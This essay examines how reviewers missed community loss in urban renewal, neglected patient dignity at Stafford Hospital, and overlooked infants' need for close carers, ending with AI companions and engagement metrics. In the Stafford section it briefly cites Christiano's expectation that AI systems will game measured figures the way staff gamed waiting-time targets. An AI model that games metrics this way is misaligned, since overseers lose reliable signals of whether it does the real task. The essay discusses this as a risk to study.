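General unhappiness would not obviously produce this pattern, and neither would faulty memory, since the women gave the first answer while the neighbourhood was still standing. But the residents had known about the plan for years by then, and the threat may have made some of them fonder of the place. A third of the women who had not much liked the West End still grieved severely for it. Perhaps they lost something they had not noticed they relied on, or perhaps the eviction itself caused their grief.

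### Better homes, fewer neighbours

Ramsden and Smith report that the Boston research team thought the city had made the distress worse by failing to find families homes that suited them. Hawkins found very few studies of how relocated people felt. Most of the literature, he wrote, reported how many families had moved from substandard to standard housing, so researchers had largely used the same measure as the programmes.

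Washington, D.C., has one of the better records of both sides. Urban renewal displaced around 23,000 people from its Southwest district, and in 1966 Daniel Thursz, a social work researcher, reported on 96 families five years after they had moved. Carolyn Swope summarises his findings in *The Southwester*, a local newspaper:

| | In Southwest | Five years after moving |
|---|---|---|
| Home in good condition | 22% | 86% |
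| Home dilapidated or in need of major repairs | almost half | none |
| Head of household not working | 52% | 62% |
| Illness seriously affecting the family | 41% | 43% |

The gains in housing were large, and they must have mattered every day to a family whose only toilet had been outdoors. But 57% of the families said they now paid more for housing, and health did not improve, although public health had been a main argument for the programme. Asked whether the people in their new area were better neighbours, 19% agreed and 41% disagreed. More than a quarter had not made one new friend in the neighbourhood in five years.

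Many of the same people still thought the government had been right to change Southwest, including 78% of those who had moved into public housing and 54% of those in private housing. Hawkins quotes Thursz as finding that 29.6% were happy they had to move and 34.7% were very sorry, while Swope reports that 55% of those in public housing and 32% of those in private housing were happy. These figures can't all be right, but both accounts agree that only about 12% preferred their old dwelling. Some people evidently liked their new home better but were still sorry to have left.

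Residents of public housing also felt more at home in their new neighbourhoods and were more hopeful about the future. Over a quarter of the families had stayed in Southwest, nearly all of them in public housing, so they may have kept more of their old ties. If so, a city could have achieved much of the improvement in housing with less loss of community by rehousing people nearby.

Hawkins's own study concerned Lansing, Michigan, where the state built a highway through a Black neighbourhood. He interviewed 61 people from 51 households. Of these, 88.6% remembered feeling some grief about the move, and four years later 57.3% still felt some, including 20 people who were extremely grieved and eight who were only slightly grieved. Another 26 were by then happy about the move to some degree.

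Forty of the 61 people saw their best friends at most a seventh as often as before, for example weekly instead of daily, and they remembered more grief than the others. This drop in contact accounts for about 11% of the variation in remembered grief. Among homeowners, though, displeasure with the price they got for the old house accounts for about 14%, so some of what Hawkins measured as grief was probably anger at a bad deal. Neither percentage is very reliable. Only seven owners were pleased with the price, and Hawkins ran 75 comparisons of this kind. Thirteen were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about four.

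Hawkins says that he expected relocation to do harm and that he sympathised with the people he interviewed, although he tried to hide this from them. He also had to rely on their memories of how they had felt four years earlier. Idealising what one has lost is a recognised sign of grief, so a person who is still grieving may describe the old street as friendlier than it was. Fried avoided most of this problem by interviewing people before the move, but Hawkins had no such interviews.

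Similar reports come from other places and decades. Michael Young and Peter Willmott, whom Hawkins quotes at second hand, compared a poor district of East London with a new housing estate in 1957. Families on the estate had better houses but saw less of their relatives and friends, and most resented the loss of the old community. Lees and Hubbard (2020) studied people displaced from six London council estates and concluded that, for them, the benefits of renewal might never outweigh the harms. Such studies may attract researchers who expect to find harm, as Hawkins did. But Fried also wrote that some West Enders were overjoyed to leave and that many felt no sense of loss. The evidence better supports the view that a large share of displaced people suffered a serious loss, alongside real gains, than the view that everybody was better off before.

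### Who was watching

The loss in the West End is on record largely because Lindemann, a psychiatrist who studied grief, worked next door. He had not set out to evaluate urban renewal, and he did not want his team to oppose it. Gans had written a critical analysis of the plans by May 1958, and in June he suggested sending a draft to West Enders and federal officials, but Lindemann turned him down in July. The hospital supported the redevelopment, and many of its staff were already suspicious of social scientists. From 1959, members of Lindemann's programme helped the relocation office deal with "uncooperative" residents and supported people in distress.

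So someone had named the good by the time demolition began, five years after the slum designation. In a 1959 paper, which Hawkins quotes, Gans wrote that clearance destroyed a working social system as well as housing, and that officials' relocation procedures took no account of that system. Discovering the damage accounted for little of the lag, since Gans found it within months. The people who could have stopped the clearance either did not hear about the damage in time or had no reason to act on it. Residents also put up little resistance early on, and the research team noted their apathy.

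A university institute planned a similar study in Lansing in 1964. It would have interviewed the people in the highway's path before they moved, but the city council voted six to nil against paying for it. The institute's director gave Hawkins three reasons. Property and banking interests wanted to help write the questionnaire. A leading local member of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, then opposed the study because he or she feared the answers would be used to justify segregated housing. And the highway department announced that it would start buying houses a year later than planned, which made the study seem less urgent. In December, after the vote, the department returned to its original timetable.

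The West End could not be restored. In a 1986 survey, 91% of former residents said they wanted to go back, but the survey came from a community development group and a newspaper for West Enders, so it probably reached mostly people who still cared. The people who benefited most from the knowledge lived across the river in Charlestown. They had watched the West End come down, so they organised early and won a say in the planning. The authority's first plan for Charlestown would have demolished 60% of the housing, and the plan it later adopted called for 20%, according to the museum's *Urban Renewal in Boston's Charlestown Neighborhood*.

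### Why community is hard to score

Housing officials work with individual households, but community exists in the ties between them. The relocation office could have moved each of the 2,700 families into a better flat and recorded 2,700 successes, and the West End community would still have been lost. In Washington, the 96 families ended up in 37 census tracts, and those outside public housing were often the only family from the study in their new neighbourhood.

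Counting households also understates the damage when a city clears only part of an area, because a tie between two neighbours survives in place only if both stay. Suppose people have friends all over a district and the city demolishes homes at random. Demolishing 20% of homes would leave 64% of ties in place (0.8 × 0.8), and demolishing 60% would leave 16% (0.4 × 0.4). On these assumptions, the change to the Charlestown plan doubled the number of households that could stay and quadrupled the number of ties that could survive. The true loss of ties would be smaller, because friends tend to live close together and demolition takes whole blocks. But a reviewer who had only the number of demolished homes could not calculate that loss.

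Community also depends on the place itself. Fried thought that home, for West Enders, extended beyond the front door into the street, where they met relatives and friends. He found that a sense of belonging mattered even to many people who had few close relationships in the area, because they knew the streets and the faces at the windows. A list of a person's friends would leave out those faces. Community is therefore difficult to move, even for a planner who keeps groups of friends together.

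A more ambitious reviewer might count club memberships, or how often neighbours talk. When Thursz asked about neighbourhood clubs, 63% of the relocated families knew of none. That probably indicates something, but a peer group in the West End had no membership list, and the number of conversations does not show what people would do for one another. The research team described the groups as bound by a wide set of mutual obligations. Most obligations show only when somebody calls on them, for instance when a parent falls ill and a neighbour takes in the children. In a quiet year, a street where people would do this may look just like one where they wouldn't. The obligations were also a by-product good that people had built up by living close together for years, so no budget or agency had figures that might have registered the loss.

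Reviewers could still have learned something by asking residents one question, how they liked living in the West End. The answers separated women with a 73% chance of severe grief from women with a 34% chance. The question does not define community or identify which part of it matters, but it would have been easy to ask in 1953, and a crude measure like this can prevent the worst losses if reviewers give it any weight. The answers were so informative, though, because everyone already knew that the plan would remove the neighbourhood. If nobody could understand the plan, the same answers would show reviewers how much residents stood to lose, but not whether the plan would take it away.

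## Dignity: the failures at Stafford Hospital

The Mid Staffordshire trust, a local body of the National Health Service (NHS), ran Stafford Hospital and a second hospital nearby in the English Midlands. Between 2005 and 2008, staff on several of Stafford's wards left patients unwashed and in soiled sheets. Over the same period the trust passed one official review after another, and in February 2008 it became a "foundation trust", a status that gives a hospital more independence. Unlike the Boston housing inspectors, who had never asked about community, Stafford's reviewers had an official definition of dignity, a national patient survey that covered it and a stream of complaints, but dignity still had almost no effect on their decisions.

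### On the wards

For the *Independent Inquiry into care provided by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust*, the barrister Robert Francis (2010) collected accounts from patients, relatives and staff. Of the 33 cases he heard about in person, 22 included serious concerns about help with using the toilet. Patients asked for a bedpan and nobody came, or a nurse promised to return in a minute and didn't. Some families took soiled sheets home to wash. In about half the cases, patients had trouble getting suitable food and drink, for example because staff put a meal out of reach and later took it away untouched.

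In January 2007 a woman visiting her mother saw an elderly man across the ward, half undressed, covered in faeces and calling out, she thought, for his wife. She covered him up and went to the nurses' station, where a nurse told her he had "lost it". Twenty-five minutes later nobody had come to wash him.

People with a grievance are more likely to contact an inquiry, and no lawyer cross-examined these witnesses. Of the 966 members of the public who got in touch, a substantial minority had only good things to say. But many of the critics had complained before any official report appeared, their stories resembled each other closely, and staff tended to confirm them.

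Francis found a few cases of staff who seemed not to care, but he more often blamed a shortage of nurses. The trust had to save £10 million at the end of the 2006–07 financial year and cut its workforce. A new director of nursing arrived in December 2006 and saw at once that the staffing levels needed checking. Her review took until March 2008 and showed that the trust had been short of nurses even before the cuts.

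Managers also had to meet a target for emergency departments to see patients and move them on within four hours, and some staff feared they could lose their jobs if they missed it. According to the Healthcare Commission's *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009), doctors left seriously ill patients to treat people with minor ailments who were about to exceed the limit. Staff also moved patients to an area with no nurses assigned to it, which "stopped the clock". Francis heard persuasive evidence that some people had tried to fabricate records. Christiano expected AI systems to find ways of improving a figure without improving what it stands for, as hospital staff did under pressure.

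### Five reviewers

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Inspectors report that the trust lacks effective oversight of its clinical work |
| 2005 | Start of the period of "appalling care" that the later public inquiry described |
| April 2007 | A published hospital guide shows an unusually high death rate |
| December 2007 | A patient's daughter starts a public campaign |
| February 2008 | The trust becomes a foundation trust |
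| March 2008 | The Healthcare Commission begins its investigation |
| March 2009 | The commission publishes its report |
| February 2010 | Francis publishes his first report |
| February 2013 | Francis publishes the report of a full public inquiry |

Two of the reviewers examined the trust before it could apply for its new status. The strategic health authority, the regional arm of the NHS, managed the trust's performance. The Department of Health then considered whether the health secretary should support the application. In the second report, the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), Francis recommended that no hospital should get this support unless it was giving safe care, and that assessors should physically inspect every ward. These recommendations suggest what the process had lacked.

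The application then went to Monitor, the regulator that granted foundation status. Monitor was mainly interested in money and management. Its executive chair, Bill Moyes, told HSJ, a trade magazine for health managers, that Monitor had since begun treating quality of care as at least as important as anything else it assessed. Monitor also said it had known about the high death rate and had been satisfied that poor care was not the cause. Francis found that the trust and the health authority had not told Monitor about their concerns over the figures.

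The Healthcare Commission, which was responsible for clinical quality, gave every trust an annual rating that relied partly on hospitals assessing themselves, as Full Fact's *First, do no harm* (2013) explains. The commission rated the quality of Mid Staffordshire's services "fair" for 2006–07 and "good" for 2007–08. In the commission's own patient survey for 2007, the trust was among the worst 20% in the country on whether patients felt staff had treated them with respect and dignity.

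Like the others, the NHS Litigation Authority, which handles negligence claims against hospitals, reviewed the trust's systems and rated its management of risk. Francis wrote in 2013 that one cause of the failure was that standards and methods of measuring compliance "did not focus on the effect of a service on patients". A hospital could have a complaints procedure, a risk policy and a balanced budget even when a patient was left sitting in his own faeces.

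The five reviewers gave less protection than their number suggests because they relied on each other. The trust's managers had more confidence in favourable outside assessments than in their own. When the scandal broke, the head of the health authority pointed out that the Healthcare Commission had rated the trust "good". The commission's chief executive said she had learned only by accident, after the decision, that Monitor had been considering the trust. If each reviewer relies on the others' ratings, adding a sixth does little good unless that reviewer goes to look at the patients.

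Talking to people did not always reveal how serious the failures were either. The chief executive of the local body that bought care from the hospital said he had spoken to patients, the campaign group and family doctors. He said he had heard concerns, but nothing as serious as what the commission later reported.

### Death rates and complaints

In his second report, Francis wrote that the hospital's failures eventually came to light partly because of its death rate, but mainly because a group of patients and relatives kept complaining.

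The best-known measure of the death rate was the hospital standardised mortality ratio, which the doctor and researcher Brian Jarman had developed at Imperial College London. A statistical model uses each patient's diagnosis, age and other circumstances to estimate their risk of dying, and the sum of these risks is the expected number of deaths. The ratio is the actual number divided by the expected number, times 100. Mid Staffordshire's ratio for 2005–06 was 127, meaning that deaths were 27% above the expected number.

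When the figure came out in April 2007, the trust set up a group to look into it, but the group put much of its effort into checking whether clerks had recorded patients' conditions wrongly. Such errors can matter, because recording an illness as milder than it is lowers the patient's calculated risk of death. The health authority commissioned research from the University of Birmingham, which found "little or no evidence" that high ratios systematically reflect poor care. That may well be true of hospitals in general, but it didn't show what was happening in Stafford. The Healthcare Commission received 11 alerts about deaths at the trust, four of them after its investigation had begun. It decided to investigate because the trust's answers lacked substance and local people were complaining about care.

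Julie Bailey, whose mother had died in the hospital, started the campaign, Cure the NHS, with a letter to a local newspaper in December 2007. Complaints had been reaching the trust for years, and it often answered them with an action plan. Francis describes how a similar complaint would then follow, about something the plan would have prevented if anyone had carried it out. The directors saw only broad themes from the complaints and were shocked when they heard the families' stories in person. Some staff had also raised concerns. The journalist Shaun Lintern reports that an emergency nurse who did so in October 2007 was so frightened by colleagues' warnings that she stopped walking to her car alone at night.

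The families knew on the day, and so did some of the staff. Almost all of the lag of about four years was the time people with authority took to believe them. As in the West End, the people closest to the damage had already named the good that was being lost. More indicators would not have helped much, because the reviewers explained away the ones they had.

The death rate was also a poor guide to dignity. It probably rose at Stafford because the shortage of staff made care both dangerous and degrading. A hospital with plenty of competent but contemptuous staff could degrade its patients without raising its death rate. If the trust had reduced deaths and changed nothing else, the commission would have had no alerts to follow up.

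### The figure of 400 to 1,200 deaths

Newspapers widely reported that between 400 and 1,200 patients had died at the trust because of poor care. The figure comes from a draft of the Healthcare Commission's report. According to Lintern, the commission's chairman removed it after Moyes and the health secretary raised concerns, though he denied that they had pressured him. Someone then leaked it to the press.

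Jarman later calculated that there had been 491 more deaths than expected from 2005 to 2008, and 1,197 over a longer period. But Full Fact's *How many people died "unnecessarily" at Mid Staffs?* (2013) reports that he objected to the term "excess deaths" and held that only a review of a patient's case notes can show whether a death was avoidable. Francis concluded that it would be unsafe to infer any number of avoidable deaths from the statistics, although Lintern attributes almost the same numbers as Jarman's to him as findings.

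Spiegelhalter (2013), in *Have there been 13 000 needless deaths at 14 NHS trusts?*, explains why it is a mistake to treat deaths above the expected number as needless. The expected number describes what would happen at a trust that matched the national average, so about half of all trusts will be above it at any time. In 2012, on a similar measure, 80 out of 142 were. A hospital with 1,270 deaths against an expected 1,000 has not necessarily caused 270 needless deaths, since the model may have missed how ill its patients were. A ratio of 100, where actual and expected deaths are equal, also doesn't mean that every death was unavoidable. Spiegelhalter had led the statistical team at an earlier hospital inquiry that used the phrase "excess deaths", and he wrote that he deeply regretted the phrase because people so easily turn it into "needless deaths".

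The number kept reappearing in the press. The Guardian's *The problem with the figures on deaths at Stafford hospital* (2015) admits that the paper had made the error at least three times in two years, despite correcting it each time. Francis still thought the death rate had warranted a serious investigation, which is a reasonable use of a crude indicator. But patients stayed at risk while officials argued about how to calculate it, and the argument continued in the press long after most people had stopped disputing the reports of soiled sheets.

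The choice of indicator can affect which hospitals get attention. In 2013 a national review chose 14 trusts for inspection because they had high death rates on one of two official measures. No trust appeared on both lists. Spiegelhalter takes this as a sign that inspectors might also have found problems at many trusts with unremarkable figures.

### Why dignity is hard to operationalize

The daughter of an elderly patient described two wards to Francis. On Ward 7, two nurses always told her father what they were going to do before they did it. On Ward 10, nurses talked to each other over his head and handled him, she said, like "a log of wood". A nurse on either ward could have turned him in bed at the same hour and ticked the same box, but his dignity depended on how the nurse treated him, which the tick doesn't record.

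A checklist could include "told the patient what would happen next", but staff in a hurry might then recite the sentence without paying attention to the patient. As with the crude floor in the sixteen-hour day, the easiest way to comply leaves out what mattered, which here is regard for the person.

People also differ in what they find respectful. One witness, a retired nurse aged 90, wanted staff to call her "Mrs", but they insisted on writing her first name on the board. Another patient had always hated her given name and went by a different one, but staff refused her daughter's request to put that name above the bed, citing confidentiality. Neither "use first names" nor "use surnames" would have suited both women, and in the second case a rule meant to protect privacy, itself part of dignity, got in the way of treating the patient with respect. The instruction "ask each patient and remember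 the answer" would have worked, but a reviewer can check it only by asking the patients.

The official definition was not much help. NHS guidance from 2001 defined dignity as "being worthy of respect", which Francis thought might be circular. A revision proposed in 2009 kept nearly the same wording and added that respect means "regard for the feelings and rights of others". The addition is sensible, but two inspectors on the same ward could easily disagree about whether they had seen such regard. Anyone defining dignity for the design of an AI system will have the same trouble.

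Patients who lose their dignity are often the least able to report it. A nurse told Francis that on average a third of the hospital's patients had dementia. Others were dying or afraid. A devout Christian said nothing when a healthcare worker mocked the palm cross on his Bible, because he feared reprisals. Many patients did not insist even on basic care, for fear of upsetting the staff. Complaints therefore fall when patients become more frightened, and a count of them will mostly miss patients without visitors to complain for them.

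Even so, the 2007 patient survey did detect the problem, though it was a crude measure. It included direct questions about respect and dignity, and the trust did badly. Mid Staffordshire was in the worst fifth of trusts on 39 of 62 questions, when the average trust would be there on about 12. A single result in the worst fifth would be weak evidence, since a fifth of trusts must always be there, just as about half must have more deaths than expected. The survey could not include patients who died on the wards, and probably reached few of the most confused, so it presumably understated the problem. Its answers were still broadly right, as were the answers about liking the West End. The commission therefore had a usable measure of dignity, but it rated the trust "good" for the same year.

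### How many assaults must a rule prevent?

A review can give dignity some weight without defining it. In the United States, the Prison Rape Elimination Act of 2003 called for national standards to prevent sexual abuse in prisons, but barred any that would impose "substantial additional costs" on prison authorities. The Department of Justice issued these standards in 2012 as *National Standards To Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Prison Rape*. Agencies must generally weigh the costs of a major rule against its benefits, and a 2011 presidential order lets them consider values that are difficult or impossible to quantify, including human dignity.

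Nobody could say how many assaults the standards would prevent, so the department could not add up the benefits. Instead, it used a break-even analysis, which according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, was meant to show that the benefits "amply justified" the costs. This kind of analysis divides the yearly cost of the rule by the value of sparing one person from assault, which gives the number of people the rule would have to protect each year to be worth its cost.

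The department put the cost of full compliance at about $6.9 billion over 15 years, or $468.5 million a year. It then estimated the value of preventing each kind of abuse, from violent rape to unwanted touching, based partly on what people would pay to avoid such a crime. By these estimates, the rule would break even if it prevented the abuse of 1,671 people a year, at an average value of about $280,000 each. About 209,000 people were victims in 2008, so a reduction of less than 1% would be enough.

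Many people find the $280,000 offensive. Rape is a crime, and a state that locks people up owes them protection from it whatever the price. What people would pay to avoid a harm also depends on how much money they have, and most prisoners have very little. Pricing the assaults also implies that enough money on the other side could make them acceptable, which is true under this method. If the standards had cost a hundred times as much, they would have needed to spare about 167,000 people a year, or 80% of all victims, to justify their cost, and the analysis would probably have counted against them.

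One advantage of the method is that the price doesn't need to be accurate. If the true value were only a tenth of the department's, the rule would break even if it spared about 16,700 people, or 8% of victims, which still seems within reach of a serious effort. Reviewers who think that no price is high enough can approve the rule on the same figures. The analysis also recorded the assaults alongside the budget, so an official who wanted to reject the rule would have to say that it could not prevent even one assault in a hundred.

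But somebody still has to judge whether the rule can prevent that many. Prison officials can judge standards they can read, such as limits on cross-gender searches or a rule for separating likely victims from likely attackers. They would have much less basis for judging an AI's plan that they could not follow. Sexual assaults are also events that researchers can count by asking prisoners in confidence, whereas there is no obvious way to count how often a nurse talks over a patient's head.

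The board at Stafford could have tried something similar with its £10 million of savings. Suppose the directors had decided that sparing a patient one night in soiled sheets was worth £2,000. The savings would then have been a mistake if they led to more than 5,000 such nights. The £2,000 figure is open to every objection above. To apply the 5,000-night threshold, the directors would also have needed to know how many such nights there were, which they could have begun to find out by walking round the wards. Reviewers can't do this when the plan is for a hospital that nobody has built yet.

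## Close relationships: infants in institutions and users of AI companions

Stafford's patients went without attention because the hospital had too few nurses. In the infant wards and foundling homes of the early twentieth century, doctors deliberately kept people away from babies because people carried germs. These doctors judged an institution mainly by how many of its babies survived, and the best institutions did well by that measure.

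### The silent ward

In 1897 an editorial in an American journal used the word "hospitalism" for the excessive death rate among babies in hospitals. German doctors blamed infection and poor feeding, with good reason. *What Do Babies Need to Thrive?* (Rowold, 2018) describes how the paediatrician Arthur Schlossmann treated every baby as a possible source of infection and hired wet nurses for their breast milk. When he arrived in Düsseldorf in 1906, the infant death rate in the local orphanage was 71.5%. In the infant hospital he founded in the city, it was 16.8% between 1907 and 1912. The two places did not take exactly the same babies, but his methods must have saved many lives.

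Relatives could bring in germs, so ideally they visited once a week and looked at the baby through a window. Most paediatricians of the time didn't think this harmed the baby. They believed that a young baby could feel pleasure and displeasure but could not yet make sense of the people around it, so trained staff could replace a mother. Schlossmann was proud that a visitor could spend over an hour in a room with fifteen of his patients "without hearing a sound", and he took the silence for contentment.

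Meinhard von Pfaundler, who had edited a textbook with Schlossmann, thought the babies were silent because they had learned that crying brought nobody. A count of crying would have given the ward an excellent score on either theory. Pfaundler argued before and during the First World War that babies need a close relationship with their mother, and his profession largely ignored him. (He was not a consistently good guide. In the 1920s he decided that babies in institutions probably came from inferior stock anyway.)

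As death rates in the homes fell, researchers began looking for subtler damage. Several studies in the 1920s found that babies in institutions lagged behind in growth and mental development. Schlossmann's daughter, Erna Eckstein-Schlossmann, also a paediatrician, concluded that healthy babies belonged in foster families and that some mental harm was unavoidable even in a well-run hospital. Survival figures could not have shown this harm, because a baby who lives but learns to talk a year late counts as a success.

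### Bakwin's ward and Spitz's foundlings

At Bellevue Hospital in New York, doctors had replaced the open infant ward with small cubicles, where masked and hooded staff moved about carefully "so as not to stir up bacteria". Parents could not come in, and nurses touched the babies as little as possible. Harry Bakwin, the chief paediatrician, reported in 1942 that none of this had reduced deaths. Babies on high-calorie diets still wasted away and gained weight only after they went home.

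The hospital then reversed its policy. It told nurses to pick up, cuddle and play with the babies, and it welcomed visits from parents. *John Bowlby and ethology* (van der Horst, 2009) reports that the death rate for babies under one fell from 30–35% to less than 10%. Bakwin had no comparison ward, and medicine was improving in other ways, so the cuddling may explain only part of the decline. But his result is still strong evidence against the isolation rules, which were meant to prevent deaths from infection, because deaths did not rise when the hospital abandoned them.

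In 1944, readers of the *British Medical Journal* argued about a new Birmingham hospital that planned to keep babies in cubicles. One correspondent cited Bakwin but was not persuaded. He replied that loneliness was a minor problem compared with infection, and that most of the patients were "not yet at a sociable age".

The psychoanalyst René Spitz compared babies in a foundling home in Mexico with babies in the nursery of a women's prison in New York State. He also looked at babies living with their families, some in a poor fishing village and some in professionals' homes. The usual figures are 91 babies in the foundling home and 220 in the prison nursery. The prisoners looked after their own babies full time. In the foundling home, wet nurses fed the babies until the third month, after which each baby shared one nurse with seven others.

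Spitz reported in 1945 that the nursery babies thrived, while the foundlings were often ill and their scores on developmental tests kept falling. A colleague continued to visit the foundling home for several years. Van Rosmalen (2015) recounts in *From security to attachment* that a third of the original group had died by the end of that period. Of the survivors still living there, who were between two and four years old, about half could eat with a spoon and only one spoke in whole sentences.

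Spitz blamed the absence of a mother. But the foundlings also had hardly any toys, never left their cots and could see little except the ceiling, so his comparison can't separate the lack of a mother from the lack of anything to do. Pinneau (1955), in *The infantile disorders of hospitalism and anaclitic depression*, found worse problems, which van der Horst groups under four headings:

- Spitz refused to say where and when he had made his observations.
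- His numbers of children were inconsistent, which suggested that he had compared different children at different ages instead of following the same ones.
- He had not allowed for differences of culture, race and class between the groups.
- The developmental tests were of doubtful validity.

The nursery babies were also less healthy than Spitz first said. In 1949 he and his colleague Katherine Wolf reported that about 100 of the 170 babies they watched there rocked themselves, and attributed the rocking to inconsistent mothering. Van Rosmalen advises readers to distrust all of Spitz's numbers, though she thinks his description of lonely infants was excellent. His silent film of the foundlings, released in 1947, probably convinced more people than his numbers did.

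Meanwhile, most British hospitals kept restricting parents' visits to sick children. Children cried for hours after their parents left, and staff took this as evidence that visits upset them. A consulting surgeon in Leeds maintained that children left alone for a day or two "forget their parents". The psychiatrist Harry Edelston had warned in 1940 that a quiet child might be hiding its feelings until it got home. Pfaundler had made much the same argument about the silent ward. In 1952 only 300 of 1,300 hospitals allowed daily visits, although the Ministry of Health had repeatedly advised it, and open visiting took decades more.

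The hospitals could have had both contact and hygiene. James Spence had been admitting mothers with their children in Newcastle since 1925. In New Zealand, the surgeons Henry and Cecile Pickerill had also done so for years, to prevent infection. They argued that a baby is born with some immunity to its mother's germs, so she is the safest person to handle it. Van der Horst suggests that doctors may have found this plan easier to accept because it was unsentimental. The Pickerills protected the bond between mother and child by giving a reason that appealed to people who counted infections.

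### Foster care by lottery

Children in institutions differ from other children in many ways besides their care, and families who adopt may choose the healthier ones. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided these problems by assigning children at random. In the early 2000s it recruited 136 children, aged 6 to 31 months, from all six of the city's institutions for young children. Researchers drew slips of paper from a hat to assign half of them to foster families, whom the project had to find, train and pay because Bucharest had very little foster care. The other half received the usual care, which at first meant staying in the institution, though the authorities could still move any child to a family.

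Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, tested the participants' IQ at age 18:

| Group | Average IQ at 18 |
|---|---|
| Assigned to foster care | 73.5 |
| Assigned to usual care | 64.7 |
| Never in an institution | 94.8 |

The estimated benefit of foster care is 9 points, but with only 95 people in the comparison, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17. This estimate probably understates the benefit of a family over a whole childhood in an institution, because by age 18 all but 13 of the children in the usual-care group had moved to some kind of family, and more than half of the foster children had lost their first foster home. The trial therefore mostly measured the benefit of getting a good family early.

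The project aimed to give children better relationships with their carers rather than to raise their IQ, but those relationships seem to be how it raised IQ. Humphreys and colleagues estimate that the quality of early care accounts for 49% of the benefit, and the child's security of attachment (roughly, how far it can rely on a particular carer for comfort and safety) accounts for 71%. The two shares overlap, which is why they add up to more than 100%. The researchers also tested height, weight, head circumference, motor development and a stress hormone, and none of them explained the benefit. A doctor who weighed and measured the children would have missed most of what was helping them. These estimates are less secure than the 9-point gain, since nobody assigned attachment at random, and foster children may also have had better food or schools.

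Age at placement mattered, but its effect varied by outcome and over time. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* (Nelson, Zeanah and Fox, 2019) reports that children placed in foster care by 24 months were more securely attached at 42 months, and had higher IQs at four and a half, than children placed later. The cutoff was about 15 months for language and 12 months for physical growth. The IQ advantage had disappeared by ages 8 and 12, perhaps because the children placed later caught up, but at 18 those placed earlier again had slightly higher IQs. The study included only 68 foster children, too few to establish these cutoffs to the month. Still, the results give little reason to expect that a mistake discovered at age five could be put right. In a separate study of Romanian children adopted in Britain, nearly all of those with lasting severe problems had been adopted after six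 months of age.

The people who had spent time in institutions scored 26 points below those who never had, after statistical adjustment. Some of this gap may come from poor care before birth or other disadvantages that the institution did not cause. But most of the gap remained even with good foster care that began at around age two.

The most recent follow-up, *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* (Mens, Jopling and colleagues, 2026), examined 139 participants at an average age of 22.6. The foster care group had a higher body mass index and larger waists than the usual-care group, and possibly more metabolic syndrome, a cluster of warning signs for heart disease and diabetes. The researchers had expected the foster care group to have healthier hearts and metabolisms. Reviewers who had only the waist measurements would conclude that the institution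 was the better place for a child. The extra weight is harmful, and doctors should watch for it, but hardly anyone would give up a family to avoid it.

### What staff ratios leave out

The Bucharest institutions had one carer for every 12 children, according to *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*, a review of research. Requiring a better ratio or a minimum number of hours of individual attention would help, because one person can't comfort 12 babies. But a home could meet both standards without any child having a close relationship.

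Suppose a rule requires that each baby get three hours of individual care a day. In one home, the same woman gives a baby all three hours. In another, 12 staff take turns and each gives the baby 15 minutes. The two homes have the same contact hours, and can have the same staff ratio, wage bill and training. If the second home replaced all 12 carers every year with equally good ones, the baby would lose everyone it knew, but none of these figures would change.

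Anna Freud and Dorothy Burlingham saw this need for a particular person in the nurseries they ran in London during the Second World War. The children there had good physical care and plenty of company. In *Infants Without Families*, Freud and Burlingham (1944) observed that small children enjoyed being with others their own age but still looked for someone besides them. They also warned that children could not form lasting attachments if the adults were remote or changed too often.

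A better rule would measure the share of a child's care that comes from its main carer, which is 100% in the first home and about 8% in the second. It could also limit how many carers a child has in a year. Officials could have collected both numbers in 1906. But a home could comply by assigning each baby one nurse who feeds and changes it without ever talking to it. The Bucharest project encouraged its foster parents to commit themselves personally to the child, beyond feeding and housing it. A contract that requires someone to turn up every day can't make them care whether that particular child is happy.

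Commitment also takes time to show. On the first day, a foster mother who will keep a child until adulthood may look just like one who will send the child back after a year. In Bucharest, the children who stayed in stable placements had the largest long-term gains in IQ. Stability may not have caused all of that difference, because children with greater difficulties are harder to keep. *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* notes that both groups also went through changes of carer, which a record marked only "in foster care" would not show.

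Researchers can measure attachment reasonably well. Trained observers watch how a child behaves with a particular carer, often during a short separation and reunion, and classify the behaviour. In Bucharest, a classification made at 42 months helped to predict IQ more than 14 years later. Close relationships between children and carers are therefore easier to measure than dignity, at least once there is an actual child and carer to observe. But a city that tried a new child care system on newborns would have to wait three and a half years for a comparable result, and by then the children would be well past the age when changing the plan would help most.

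Adult relationships are harder still to assess by indicators, because adults have several and value them for different reasons. If a daughter stops calling her widowed father and a kind volunteer calls him for the same half-hour each week instead, a survey of his social contact will show no change. But his relationship with his daughter cannot continue without her, unlike a network of neighbours, which can survive when one family leaves.

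### Conversation without another person

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use as a friend, partner or confidant. Some companies design products for this purpose, and many people use general assistants the same way. The company running the chatbot can easily see how often a user returns, how long each conversation lasts and how the user rates it, but usually can't see whether the user has stopped having dinner with friends.

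Suppose someone talks to friends for an hour a day. A year later they spend half an hour with friends and an hour and a half with an AI companion. Their total conversation time has doubled and the company has a loyal, satisfied customer, but their time with friends has halved. Christiano's argument about easy targets applies here, because a company can test thousands of small changes to a chatbot and keep whichever ones bring users back. The companion might still be good for this person. They may have cut back on friends they didn't like, or the companion may have helped them through a bad year. Someone who has nobody to talk to may lose little by using one.

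In the short experiments reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025), talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person and more than watching videos. In one study, the companion kept reducing loneliness over a week. Much of the effect seemed to come from feeling heard. This is good evidence that companions relieve loneliness in the short term, but it doesn't show that people end up with better relationships.

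*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a longer trial, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 people over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The assigned conditions made little consistent difference. The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with others.

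The researchers did not assign how much people used the chatbot beyond a small daily minimum, so heavy use may have caused loneliness, lonely people may have chosen heavy use, or both could be true of the same person. The trial also can't show whether four weeks with a chatbot is better or worse than four weeks without one, because everyone in it had one.

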